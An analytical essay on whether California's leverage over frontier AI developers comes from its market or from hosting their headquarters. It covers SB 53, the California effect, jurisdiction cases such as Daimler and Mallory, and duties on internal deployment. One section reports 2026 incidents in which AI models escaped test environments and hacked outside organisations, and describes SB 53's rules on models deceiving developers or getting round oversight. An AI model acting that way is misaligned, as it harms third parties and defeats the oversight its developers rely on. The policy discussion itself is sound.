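# The concentration of frontier AI developers in California as a source of state leverage

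## Where the leading developers are based and what leverage means

Most of the Western companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence are headquartered in the San Francisco Bay Area. OpenAI and Anthropic are in San Francisco itself, and Google, Meta and xAI are a short drive south. California has two kinds of leverage over these companies. It can set conditions on what they sell to its residents, as any state can, and it can set rules for the executives and researchers who work in the state, which few other governments can do. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a strict AI safety bill. A year later he signed a milder successor, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

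People disagree about how much leverage the concentration gives California. One view is that the state's power comes from the size of its market and would be much the same if the companies were based in Texas. Another is that hosting the companies gives the state leverage that a large market alone could not. A third is that hosting them weakens California, because it would lose jobs and tax revenue if they left, and the companies know it.

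After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls the state the epicentre of global AI innovation and infers from this that it has the capability and the responsibility to help keep the technology safe. The report's examples of leading models in March 2025 came from eight developers. Three are Chinese (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent). The other five (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) all run their AI work from the Bay Area or have their head office there.

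### The developers and their addresses

| Developer | Headquarters | Incorporation | Main research sites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | San Francisco, California | Delaware | San Francisco |
| Anthropic | San Francisco, California | Delaware | San Francisco, London |
| Google and Google DeepMind | Mountain View, California; DeepMind in London | Delaware (Alphabet, the parent) | Mountain View, London |
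| Meta | Menlo Park, California | Delaware | Menlo Park, New York, Paris |
| xAI | Palo Alto, California; its parent, SpaceX, in Starbase, Texas | Texas (SpaceX, the parent) | Palo Alto |
| Microsoft | Redmond, Washington | Washington | Redmond, Bay Area, London |
| Amazon | Seattle, Washington | Delaware | Seattle, San Francisco |
| Mistral | Paris, France | France | Paris |

The table lists no company as incorporated in California. The xAI row is based on documents from 2026. The other rows give each company's well-known, long-standing position and were not checked against recent filings. Their incorporation entries in particular may be out of date, because a company can reincorporate in another state without moving its offices.

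xAI needs more explanation than the rest. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, and his rocket company SpaceX acquired it with effect from 2 February 2026. In SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed in June to sell shares to the public, the company describes itself as a Texas corporation with its principal executive offices in Starbase, a town it built on the Texas coast. That might suggest that xAI is now Texan. But Boswell, Carlisle and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the real estate supporting SpaceX's growth ambitions*, place xAI's own headquarters in an office park in Palo Alto, where its space has grown to nearly 200,000 square feet, and they quote SpaceX telling investors that it keeps its AI research teams there to attract and retain talent. So the answer depends on which company one asks about. The parent is Texan and the AI business runs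 from California.

xAI's name has also changed. *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026) reported the first change in July, and *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026) reported in October that Musk wanted to change the name again, to SpaceXSI. Most readers will still recognise theco​mpany as xAI.

### The "32 of 50" figure

Another figure often cited in this debate is that California is home to 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies. Newsom used it in his message vetoing SB 1047. In March 2025, the California Governor's Office put it in the headline of *ICYMI* (2025) without naming the list behind it. The office gave the figure as 33 in June (California Governor's Office, 2025), 32 in September in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), and 33 again in December.

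Other accounts disagree about where the figure of 32 comes from. Wharton's *SB 53*, an explainer from the business school's Accountable AI Lab, credits it to the Stanford AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics. This looks like a misreading, because the September release gives the unsourced 32 just before some job-posting figures that do come from the Index, and Wharton cites the two together. Newsom gave another origin in a video interview, where he spoke of the top 50 companies by "market cap", according to the machine transcript in PolitiQuote's *Gavin Newsom*. A ranking by market capitalisation would leave out companies whose shares aren't publicly traded.

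The governor's number most likely comes from the Forbes AI 50, an annual list of promising AI companies. Axios' *California goes all in on AI* (2023) already used that list to measure the state's lead, putting California's share of its American members at over 80%. AIxploria's *Forbes AI 50 2026*, a weak source but the only one here with a count, finds 33 companies headquartered in California on this year's list. Small yearly changes to the list would also explain why the governor's number varies between 32 and 33. This evidence is circumstantial, since the governor's office named no list in March 2025 or when Newsom signed SB 53.

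If the figure of 32 comes from Forbes, it counts only privately held companies, as People Matters' *Mira Murati, Fei-Fei Li and Minna Song among four women leaders* notes, so it excludes Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The Forbes list does include Cursor, Perplexity, Harvey and Suno, which are best known for applications: a code editor, a search tool, legal software and a music generator. SB 53, by Wharton's own account, applies to only a handful of developers. The figure is decent evidence that AI start-ups cluster in California, but poor evidence of what people use it to prove, which is the state's hold on the companies that train the largest models. The expert report's five out of five is better evidence of that hold, even though it is a list of examples and not a census.

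California leads the country in AI work generally but has nowhere near a monopoly. It had 15.7% of American AI job postings in 2024, compared with 8.8% for Texas and 5.8% for New York, according to Stanford figures that the California Governor's Office quotes. The extreme concentration is in the head offices and core laboratories of a few companies.

### Five ties between a company and a state

A company can have several connections to a state at once, each giving the state a different kind of power. Its headquarters is where its senior officers run it from. Its place of incorporation is where it holds its charter, and the law there governs matters such as directors' duties to shareholders. Either can make the company "at home" in a state, so that courts there can hear any claim against it (general jurisdiction). A workplace brings the company under the state's employment law, and a data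 centre needs land, power and permits. Customers give a state grounds to regulate what the company sells them, wherever the company is based.

A company can easily cut some of these ties while keeping others. SpaceX, for example, moved its headquarters from California to Texas in 2024. Yet Boswell and colleagues report that the city of Hawthorne, near Los Angeles, still lists it as the largest local employer, with more than 6,000 staff. The cover page of its share filing also gives a Hawthorne address for copies to the chief financial officer.

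xAI's computers are somewhere else again. Its two Colossus data centres in operation or development in Memphis are in Tennessee, and it has bought land for a third just over the border in Southaven, Mississippi. When community groups sued xAI for running gas turbines at the Memphis sites without permits, the dispute concerned pollution and power in Tennessee, and California had no part in it. The company has also taken a floor of an office tower in Bellevue, Washington, about 25,000 square feet, according to Sumrall, in *Elon Musk's AI company xAI expands to Bellevue with new office lease*. That is small next to Palo Alto, but it is a second place where staff could work.

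Grok, xAI's chatbot, also has users everywhere, including California. SpaceX warns its investors that conflicting rules may force it to limit or modify AI features in particular markets, and it names SB 53 among the laws that may impose requirements on it. Although SpaceX is chartered in Texas, its lawyers evidently do not think it can ignore California law. How far SB 53's wording reaches, and through which of these ties, is a separate legal question.

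### What SB 53 requires

GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the act as Newsom signed it. The act covers frontier developers, meaning companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts heavier duties on "large" ones, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, where the model helps to make a weapon, commits a serious crime without human oversight or escapes control. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency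 Services within 15 days, and alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers must also send that office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. No frontier developer may retaliate against staff responsible for critical safety risks for reporting serious dangers or violations through protected channels, and large developers must give these staff an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. Only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties, which apply only to large frontier developers and cannot exceed $1 million per violation.

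SB 53 is lighter than its predecessor, SB 1047. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the earlier bill would have required a full-shutdown capability, yearly outside audits and incident reports within 72 hours, with penalties that rose with the cost of the computing used to train a model. SB 53's definitions may still change. The California Department of Technology must recommend any updates to them by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but only the legislature can adopt them.

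### Leverage in three quantities

Writers on SB 53 often conflate California's market with the headquarters located there. Wharton says that the 32 companies give California "unique leverage", and puts this under the heading of the California effect. But the California effect is a theory about customers, in which a strict Californian rule spreads because companies want the Californian market and find it easier to follow one standard everywhere. The number of head offices in the state plays no part in that theory. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* draws the same kind of inference, from the 32 companies to global repercussions for any AI rule that California enforces. The conclusion could be true, but the head offices don't establish it without some account of why a company would obey rather than move its head office.

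Three quantities make the difference easier to see.

- *C* is the cost to the company of obeying a rule. It includes staff and paperwork, and also any profit lost because the rule delays a product or forbids it.
- *M* is the profit the company would lose by leaving the Californian market.
- *R* is the cost of moving out of the state: new offices, severance, disruption, and above all the people who decline to come.

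California uses market-access leverage when a rule applies to companies that sell to Californians. A company can escape such a rule by no longer selling to them, so it obeys when *C* < *M*. The state uses location leverage when a rule applies to companies with headquarters, staff or activities there. A company can escape that rule by moving them, so it obeys when *C* < *R*. The larger *M* or *R* is, the more the state can ask for.

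A rule can also use both ties, and then the drafting matters a great deal. If it covers any company that either sells in California or operates there, a company can escape it only by giving up both, so it obeys when *C* < *M* + *R*. If the rule covers only companies that do both, giving up either one is enough, and the state's leverage shrinks to the smaller of *M* and *R*.

Any state with customers has some *M* over all eight companies in the table, including Mistral, and a more populous state has more. *R* depends on what a company has in the state that it could move. In California, that is most of the organisation for OpenAI and Anthropic, some offices for Microsoft, and close to nothing for Mistral. Location leverage, whatever it turns out to be worth, is therefore much more specific to California than *M* is, and it varies much more between companies.

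The comparison leaves out partial departures, in which a company withholds one model from Californian users or moves one team. *M* or *R* then covers only what the company withholds or moves. A company can also stay, disobey and pay the fine. The inequalities assume that the state can make this more expensive than obeying, which may not be true if the fine is capped at a low amount. The three quantities must also cover the same period, because *M* is a yearly loss, *C* usually recurs too, and *R* is mostly a one-time cost.

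A hypothetical company, not modelled on any real developer, can illustrate the sizes involved. It has annual revenue of $40 billion, 6% of it from California, and a profit margin of 50%. It employs 5,000 people, 3,500 of them in the Bay Area. California has about 12% of the US population, so its share of revenue would be roughly 6% if half the company's sales were American and Californians bought at the same rate as other Americans.

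Its Californian revenue is 6% of $40 billion, or $2.4 billion. At a 50% margin, *M* is $1.2 billion a year. This is probably low, because the cost of training a model does not fall when some customers disappear; if none of the company's costs fell, the loss would be the full $2.4 billion. If *M* is $1.2 billion, the company would readily obey a sales rule that costs it $100 million a year, but would leave the Californian market over one that costs $2 billion a year. A single maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million, less than a thousandth of *M*, so if the company obeys that law, the size of a single fine is unlikely to be the reason.

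*R* is harder to estimate because it depends on how the 3,500 people in the Bay Area would respond. A one-off move would cost as much as a year of lost Californian profit if it came to about $343,000 per Bay Area employee, and as much as ten years of lost profit, before discounting, if it came to about $3.4 million each.

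## The case that California's power comes from its market

The hypothetical company would lose about $1.2 billion a year by leaving the California market, wherever its head office was. The classic account of how a state can use that kind of pressure is the political scientist David Vogel's book *Trading Up* (1995), which ends with a chapter called "The California effect". Vogel argued that trade can push regulatory standards up, since companies that want to sell in a large, strict market have to meet its rules. This effect works against the one people commonly worry about, in which trade weakens regulation because business moves to wherever the rules are lax. Vogel's main example was car exhaust.

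### How Californian car standards spread

California started regulating vehicle emissions in 1957, almost a decade before the federal government began developing a national programme. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) reports that a federal official told Congress in 1965 that carmakers would go out of their minds trying to design for a different standard in every state. It adds that by 1967 several states were preparing to follow California, and the carmakers asked for a single national standard.

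Congress gave carmakers most of what they wanted by barring states from setting emission standards for new cars. But it told the government to waive the ban for any state that had adopted its own standards before 30 March 1966, which only California had done. The state still needs a waiver for each new standard, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must grant it unless one of a few exceptions applies. In 1977 Congress let other states adopt California's standards as long as they copied them exactly. It reasoned that this would add little burden because carmakers had to build cars for California anyway. In 1990 it forbade those states from doing anything that would force carmakers to build a "third vehicle", different from both the federal and the Californian one.

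Carmakers therefore face at most two standards, and they have often found it easier to build to the stricter one. Vogel explains in Ma and Woods (2022), *The impact of California's environmental regulations ripples across the U.S*, that a company that doesn't want to make a separate product for California might as well make everything to Californian standards. Californians accounted for about one in eight dollars of American consumer spending in 2020. German carmakers sold so many cars in California that in the 1970s they lobbied for European standards as close as possible to the state's. Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026) calls the state's early rules a major reason why catalytic converters are now standard.

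By 2025, 17 other states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's standards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025). California estimates that it and these states made up about 40% of new light-duty vehicle registrations in 2023. A carmaker that refused to meet the shared standards would therefore lose a much larger market than California's alone.

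The statistical evidence is mixed. Perkins and Neumayer (2012), in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, found a pattern consistent with the theory among developing countries that export cars and parts to countries with stricter emission standards. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, looked at what American states spent on reducing pollution from 1977 to 1994 and found that California had at best a minor influence on the others. But total spending on reducing pollution is a poor test of a theory about products, because a carmaker has a reason to build one car for the whole country, while a factory in Ohio has no reason to follow California's rules for factories.

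A bigger problem with the car example is that California's power depends on federal permission. Congress disapproved three of the state's waivers in May 2025, and the EPA announced in June 2026 that it was sending Congress four more for review, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported. The EPA partly justified this by citing the rules' "national effects", so even the agency trying to undo them accepts that they reach beyond California. The state sued, and in September a judge in Washington blocked the EPA's move (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules to Congress*). In November, Setty (2026) reported in *Fuel Groups Say Courts Must Stay Out Of Calif. Waiver Fight* that oil and gas groups had asked an appeals court to reverse that ruling.

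SB 53 needed no waiver, but no AI equivalent of the third-vehicle ban requires other states' laws to match it. New York and Illinois already have frontier safety laws. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from the office of Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, ranks these laws and California's as the three strongest in the country. If such laws diverge, a developer may have to meet the strictest part of each.

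### Bradford's conditions applied to AI

The legal scholar Anu Bradford extended Vogel's idea to the European Union in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). In a later interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), she lists five conditions that must hold before a jurisdiction's rules spread through the market alone. The jurisdiction must have a large consumer market, the capacity to regulate, and the political will to set strict rules. The rules must apply to something that can't move away, and companies must prefer not to vary their products from one market to another. She thought only the EU met all five.

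California's market is reasonably large, with about 39 million people who spend a lot. But Bradford has in mind a market that companies can't avoid, and the EU has more than ten times California's population.

California's regulatory capacity is weaker for AI than for cars. The California Air Resources Board, a specialist agency, has written and enforced vehicle standards for decades. SB 53 created no comparable agency and relies on the state's emergency services office and the Attorney General, which have many other duties.

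Political will is also in doubt, since Newsom vetoed the strict bill and signed the mild one, SB 53. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says that much of SB 53 codifies what the major companies already claim to do. If that's right, *C*, the cost of obeying, is small, and the companies' compliance is weak evidence of California's power over them.

Bradford's theory most favours the market view in its condition that the target of a rule can't move. She points out that capital can leave when rules become a burden, but consumers stay put. Californians won't leave the state to get a less regulated chatbot, so a company can't escape a rule about serving them by relocating. If a rule instead covers laboratories in San Francisco, the company can at least threaten to move its offices and researchers.

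Whether developers can split their products is harder to judge because it depends on what the rule covers. Bradford separates legal, technical and economic obstacles to splitting, and adds that some companies keep one standard to protect their reputation. Training a frontier model costs so much that no developer would train a second one for California alone. Safety testing before release covers every copy of the model, and anyone in the world can read a safety framework published in California. A company would also find it awkward to tell users in other states that their version had skipped the tests. But after training, developers can easily change how a chatbot behaves in one state, for example by showing a warning, switching off a feature or setting an age limit only for users there. California's rules about training and testing are therefore more likely to spread than its rules about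 how chatbots behave.

### The argument that moving gains nothing

The strongest version of the market view is that a company that threatens to leave California would still have to obey the state's rules on products sold there. Suppose a law applies to anyone who offers a model to Californians. Developers in San Francisco, Austin and Paris all have to obey it. If the San Francisco company moves to Austin, it pays for the move without escaping the law. It could escape only by giving up its Californian customers, and it wouldn't have to move to do that. California already regulates pork this way. Its rules about how farmers keep their pigs apply to meat sold in the state, wherever the farm is.

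Wiener defended SB 1047 on these grounds in 2024. When OpenAI suggested that companies would leave California if the bill passed, he called this a "tired argument" and replied that the bill would still bind businesses that served Californians from elsewhere, according to Fortune (2024). A commentary in CalMatters (2024) also dismissed the threats to leave as hollow. But the California Chamber of Commerce, which was leading a coalition against the bill, reported in *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024) that the consultancy Encina Advisors had forecast that substantial parts of the state's AI industry would shut down or move away if the bill became law. If Wiener was right about the bill's reach, companies could not have escaped its requirements just by moving, so they would have needed another reason to leave.

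OpenAI's letter opposing SB 1047 quoted a warning from Representative Zoe Lofgren that companies might "incorporate in other jurisdictions or simply not release models in California". Incorporating elsewhere would not exempt a company from a rule based on where users are, and OpenAI and Anthropic already have Delaware charters. Not releasing a model in California would avoid such a rule, even for a company that stays in San Francisco.

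Some Californian AI laws clearly work like this. According to *California Dreaming*, a briefing for businesses in Asia by the law firm TSMP, SB 243 binds any company that offers companion chatbots to users in California, wherever the developer is based. Users can sue for $1,000 per violation. The briefing compares SB 243 to policing a shop front and SB 53 to regulating the factory behind it. Wiener's argument is simplest for laws like SB 243, because the sale takes place where the customer is. The developer may be somewhere else, and whether SB 53 applies to a developer outside California depends on the law's wording.

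Brookings, much like Wharton, mixes arguments about California's market with arguments about companies' head offices. It expects SB 53 to set a national standard because most major AI companies operate in California, and adds that companies are unlikely to keep different safety practices in different states. Only the second point is about the market. Wharton also warns that companies might relocate to escape requirements they find too heavy, which makes sense only if the requirements stop applying once they move.

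### What the market is worth to a developer

The invented company's yearly loss, *M*, of $1.2 billion is easier to compare with a one-off cost, such as moving offices, when converted to a single sum. If the loss continues forever and the company discounts future money at 10% a year, the sum is $1.2 billion divided by 0.10, or $12 billion. If Californian profit would otherwise have grown by 5% a year, the sum doubles to $24 billion.

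Other assumptions matter as much:

| What the company gives up | Lost profit per year | Value at a 10% discount rate, no growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All Californian sales, at a 50% margin | $1.2 billion | $12 billion |
| The same sales, if none of its costs fall | $2.4 billion | $24 billion |
| All Californian sales, if they are 10% of revenue | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| One product that makes up a quarter of Californian sales | $0.3 billion | $3 billion |
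| Sales in a group of states with 40% of its American revenue | $4 billion | $40 billion |

The last row uses the 40% figure from the car case, again on the assumption that half the company's revenue is American. If other states copied a Californian AI law closely enough, a developer that refused to comply would have more than three times as much to lose, even if it had no office in any of those states.

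On the market view, California's power also has a limit. A rule that a company can't confine to California reduces its profit everywhere, but leaving the state would lose it only its Californian profit. The hypothetical company makes $20 billion a year worldwide. If such a rule cuts its worldwide profit by 5%, the cost is $1 billion, which is less than *M*, so the company obeys and the rule spreads. If the rule cuts worldwide profit by 10%, the cost is $2 billion and the company does better to leave. So the most that California can impose through its market alone is a cost equal to the state's share of the company's worldwide profit, here 6%. Publishing a safety framework almost certainly costs far less than that. A rule that held back every major release for several months might cost more.

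### Could a company simply leave California out?

A company can use billing addresses and approximate location to refuse online customers in California while still serving the other 49 states. Some Californians would get around the block, but the company would have given up most of the state's market. Companies have withheld AI products from the European Union, which has a much larger population than California. Google launched its Bard chatbot in about 180 countries in May 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, while privacy regulators there asked questions. In June 2024 Apple said it would delay its Apple Intelligence features in the EU and blamed the bloc's competition rules. The features reached European iPhones the following spring. Meta said in July 2024 that it would not release its coming multimodal Llama models in the EU because it found the regulation too unpredictable.

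Companies have also withheld products or features from individual American states. Sony has declined to sell Aibo, a robot dog that recognises faces, in Illinois because of the state's law on biometric data. In 2018 Google excluded users in Illinois and Texas, which has a similar law, from an app feature that matched selfies with paintings.

These cases show that companies can withhold a product from one place and are willing to do so. They are weaker evidence that a developer would leave California altogether. Google and Apple eventually launched in Europe, and none of the companies gave up its main business in the place where it withheld a product. Losing sales of a robot dog in Illinois matters little to a company, but models are the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic. If either withheld its best model from California, it would give its customers there a reason to switch to a competitor.

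Business customers make withdrawal even more expensive. Many of the Californian start-ups counted in the governor's 32, such as Harvey and Perplexity, build products on models that other companies train. A developer that cut them off would lose the fees they pay to serve users in Ohio and Japan as well as in California, so the 6% in the example could be too low. The cluster of AI companies therefore does matter to the market view, because many of them are customers.

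The developer's own staff are a further difficulty, because thousands of them work in the Bay Area and use its newest models, often before anyone outside the company can. If a law covered only sales, they could keep using a model that the developer had withheld from Californian customers. If it covered use inside the company as well, the developer would also have to stop its own researchers from using the model or move them out of the state.

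## The case that California's power comes from hosting the companies

Researchers in San Francisco can use a new model for months before any customer sees it, and a rule about sales does little to constrain them during that time. This is the best starting point for arguing that hosting the companies gives California power that its market can't. California's officials usually make a less precise argument.

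### What the state's officials claim

In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) wrote that researchers and developers in the state have created more leading AI companies than those in any other region. He concluded that California has a "unique opportunity to provide a blueprint" for policy elsewhere. But other governments can copy or ignore a blueprint, and a state can offer one without hosting AI companies. Colorado, for example, passed a law on AI developers' duties in 2024, though none of the leading developers has its head office there.

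In a 2025 report that Newsom commissioned, Bommasani and colleagues also write mostly about influence. They hope California's governance can set an example with worldwide impact, and they expect state policies to have "national ripple effects". They name no legal power that California gains from hosting the companies' head offices, and they decline to argue for or against any bill. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Ziosi and colleagues expect the state's choices in carrying out the act to matter across the United States and abroad. When Newsom signed SB 813, a law on independent safety assessments, in September 2026, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office described California as "taking the lead" because Washington had not (*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

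Only one sentence in Newsom's message comes close to a claim about power. He wrote that SB 53 lets Californians, "and by extension, the nation", have more confidence that companies develop frontier models responsibly. The law could have that national effect because a developer trains one model for all its customers, as the market view holds, or because the development happens where California can supervise it. Newsom didn't say which, so the legal case for hosting has to come from court decisions and the text of SB 53.

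### Lawsuits about anything, from anywhere

A state's courts can hear some claims against almost any company that does business there. If a chatbot harms a customer in Fresno, a California court can hear the claim wherever the company is based, because the claim arises from the company's business in California. Lawyers call this specific jurisdiction. General jurisdiction is much wider because it also covers claims that have nothing to do with the state.

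In *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court sharply limited which companies face general jurisdiction. In 2004, 22 residents of Argentina sued the German carmaker in a federal court in California. They alleged that its Argentinian subsidiary had helped the security forces kidnap, torture and kill workers during the dictatorship of 1976 to 1983. None of this had happened in the United States. To connect Daimler to California, the plaintiffs relied on another subsidiary, Mercedes-Benz USA, which had several facilities in the state and sold more luxury cars there than anyone else. Its Californian sales made up 2.4% of Daimler's sales worldwide.

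The justices held that this wasn't enough, even if they treated the American subsidiary's activities as Daimler's own. A company is normally at home only where it is incorporated and has its principal place of business. If large sales were enough, every state where a company sold heavily could hear every claim against it. The plaintiffs' lawyer had accepted that, on his theory, a Polish driver whose Mercedes overturned in Poland could sue over its design in California. The court left room for an exceptional case in which a company's operations elsewhere are so substantial that it is at home there too, but said Daimler's fell far short of that.

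*Daimler* therefore distinguishes clearly between hosting a company and buying from it. Getting 6% of its revenue from California would not make the hypothetical company at home there, but a head office in San Francisco would, even if it had no Californian customers. OpenAI and Anthropic have Delaware charters and San Francisco headquarters, so they are at home in both states. A Californian court could hear a claim against Anthropic over something its staff did in London. It normally couldn't hear one against Mistral over something its staff did in Paris, unless the claim was connected to Mistral's business in California.

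General jurisdiction gives California limited power over the companies based there. The state's courts can hear a claim about events in London, but they may have to apply English law. Private plaintiffs bring most such claims, so general jurisdiction gives California's judges and juries a role but adds little to what its governor or legislature can demand. The state also doesn't need it to enforce an ordinary sales rule, because specific jurisdiction already covers a company's dealings with Californians.

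The U.S. Supreme Court then made general jurisdiction less exclusive to a company's home state in *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern Railway Co.* (2023). Robert Mallory had worked for the railway in Ohio and Virginia for nearly 20 years and blamed the work for his cancer. The company was chartered and headquartered in Virginia, but Mallory sued in Pennsylvania. Pennsylvania law requires outside companies that register to do business there to accept lawsuits on any subject, and Norfolk Southern had registered in 1998. The justices held 5–4 that such a law does not violate due process. They relied on a 1917 case in which an insurer had to defend a claim in Missouri over a fire in Colorado.

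A state can pass a law that lets its courts hear any lawsuit against a company registered there, a power *Daimler* otherwise reserves for the company's home state. The reach of this rule depends on whether other states pass laws like Pennsylvania's, as Howe pointed out in *Court upholds state corporate registration law in major personal jurisdiction case*. California's courts have traditionally not treated registration as blanket consent to be sued, so the state would probably need new legislation to gain this power.

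Courts could still strike down such laws. The law firm Paul, Weiss noted that the justices sent the case back to Pennsylvania's highest court to consider whether the statute violates the dormant Commerce Clause, which bars states from unduly burdening interstate trade. Justice Samuel Alito, who cast one of the five majority votes, suggested that the railway could still win on that ground, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). The four dissenters thought that Pennsylvania was intruding on other states. However that question is resolved, California has jurisdiction over companies headquartered there, but only as long as they stay, and Norfolk Southern moved its head office to Georgia after Mallory sued.

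### Acting before anything is on sale

A sales rule usually takes effect when a product reaches customers. By then the developer has already trained the model, tested it and stored its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. If someone steals the weights or the model breaks out of a test before release, a ban on selling it comes too late. Bommasani and colleagues give a more general reason to act early, arguing from the history of the internet that early technical choices can persist long after their risks become clear.

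SB 53 applies to models before their release. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model it intends to take past the computing threshold. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers development, storage and use as well as deployment. Large developers must also explain in their safety frameworks how they protect unreleased model weights.

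A large developer doesn't have to publish its transparency report, which summarises its risk assessments for a particular model, until it deploys that model. Deployment means making the model available to outsiders, unless it is mainly for testing. A developer can therefore publish its safety results on launch day, months after it finished training.

Hacks by AI models in 2026 exposed a gap in the act. That summer, OpenAI admitted that one of its models had escaped a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three outside organisations in a similar way, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack and that its author,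 Scott Wiener, thought this was a mistake.

The act's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain the gap. Three of its four categories require death, injury or mass harm that counts as catastrophic. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. A model can break into another company's computers without meeting any of these tests.

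In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the act (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the state to require monitoring of models "under training or evaluation" for attempts to get past other organisations' security and compromise their confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Both proposals concern work done before a sale.

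California had considered going further in 2024. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a version of SB 1047 that would have created a state division to oversee developers' risk assessments and prohibited the use of models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or enormous economic damage. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that the state published new recommendations for AI safety legislation on 18 November 2026, including safety standards, ongoing oversight of developers and ways to respond to emergencies. The legislature would have to turn them into law.

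### Models that no customer uses

A developer may also keep a model for itself, for example to write code or run experiments that help build the next one. Customers can't boycott such a model, and a state can't threaten to keep it off the market. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) traces a weakness in frontier AI laws, including SB 53, to assumptions inherited from product regulation: that development ends before deployment begins, that risk comes from use outside the company, and that duties start when a product enters the market. The paper adds that outsiders can observe signals from a public release but not from internal use.

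SB 53 nevertheless contains several rules on internal use. As the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explained soon after Newsom signed the act, it recognises that a model can be dangerous even if only the company's employees use it. Suppose that a large developer in San Francisco finishes a model in March and gives it to 500 of its own researchers, with no plan to sell it. The developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report, because it hasn't deployed the model. It does have other duties:

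- Its published framework must explain how it reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company.
- The framework must also cover how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that the model gets round the systems meant to oversee it.
- It must send the Office of Emergency Services its regular summaries of these risks.
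- Any report it makes of a critical safety incident must state whether the incident was associated with internal use.

Cal OES has set up a confidential channel for these reports, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The office must limit access to staff who need the information, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. California can therefore learn about risks that neither customers nor most other governments can see. Bommasani and colleagues note that experts are uncertain how companies' internal use of AI affects the pace of further AI development, and these summaries could eventually provide some evidence.

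But the duties are light. The act doesn't define "extensively". The state receives a summary of whatever assessment the developer has made, and the act gives no official the power to inspect the model or order the company to stop using it. A false statement about catastrophic risk violates the act, but an official with only a summary would struggle to spot one.

The leverage that California gets from location is clearest for a company with no customers. Suppose a laboratory sells nothing and employs 300 people in the Bay Area. It has no Californian profit to lose, so *M* is zero and the state cannot make it comply by threatening its sales. If moving would cost $1 million per employee, *R* is $300 million, and the state could impose a rule costing the laboratory up to that much before leaving became the better choice. A similar real company is Safe Superintelligence, a start-up with an office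 in Palo Alto, which announced in 2024 that it would release no product until it had built a safe superintelligent system.

SB 53 gives up most of this advantage. Its duties on internal use apply only to large frontier developers, and a laboratory that sells nothing would fall below the $500 million revenue threshold unless it belonged to a larger group. Such a laboratory would have to report critical safety incidents if it trained a big enough model, but the act sets no fine for small developers that fail to report. The legislature wanted to spare smaller companies, but it also exempted from the internal-use duties the kind of company over which California has leverage only through location, not through market access.

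### Witnesses, documents and officers

Hosting the companies makes it easier for California to question the people who work for them. A California court can order residents of the state to testify, but the state's Code of Civil Procedure excuses witnesses who live elsewhere. A lawyer who wants to question an unwilling engineer in Austin generally needs help from a Texas court. Most of the people who built the leading models at OpenAI and Anthropic live near San Francisco, so California courts can order them to testify. The state's employment law also protects some of those who volunteer information.

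Access to company documents depends less on location. Once a company is a party to a lawsuit, the court can order it to hand over records it controls, whether they are stored in San Francisco or Tennessee. SB 53 helps a little by requiring developers who redact a published safety document to keep an unredacted copy for five years. Even so, internal records may be hard to interpret without help from the people who wrote them. Bommasani and colleagues point out that oil companies documented the risks of climate change internally, and they argue that outsiders need ways to check an industry's claims about safety.

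Executives can also be sued personally in California. Under *Daimler*, a person is at home where they are domiciled, so California's courts can hear a suit on any subject against a chief executive who lives in San Francisco. Moving away protects an executive only partly. In *Mallory*, Justice Neil Gorsuch recalled the case of Dennis Burnham, who lived in New Jersey and was on a business trip to California when his estranged wife had him served with divorce papers. The Supreme Court unanimously let the California court hear the case. An executive who moves to Texas but returns for meetings also risks being served during a visit.

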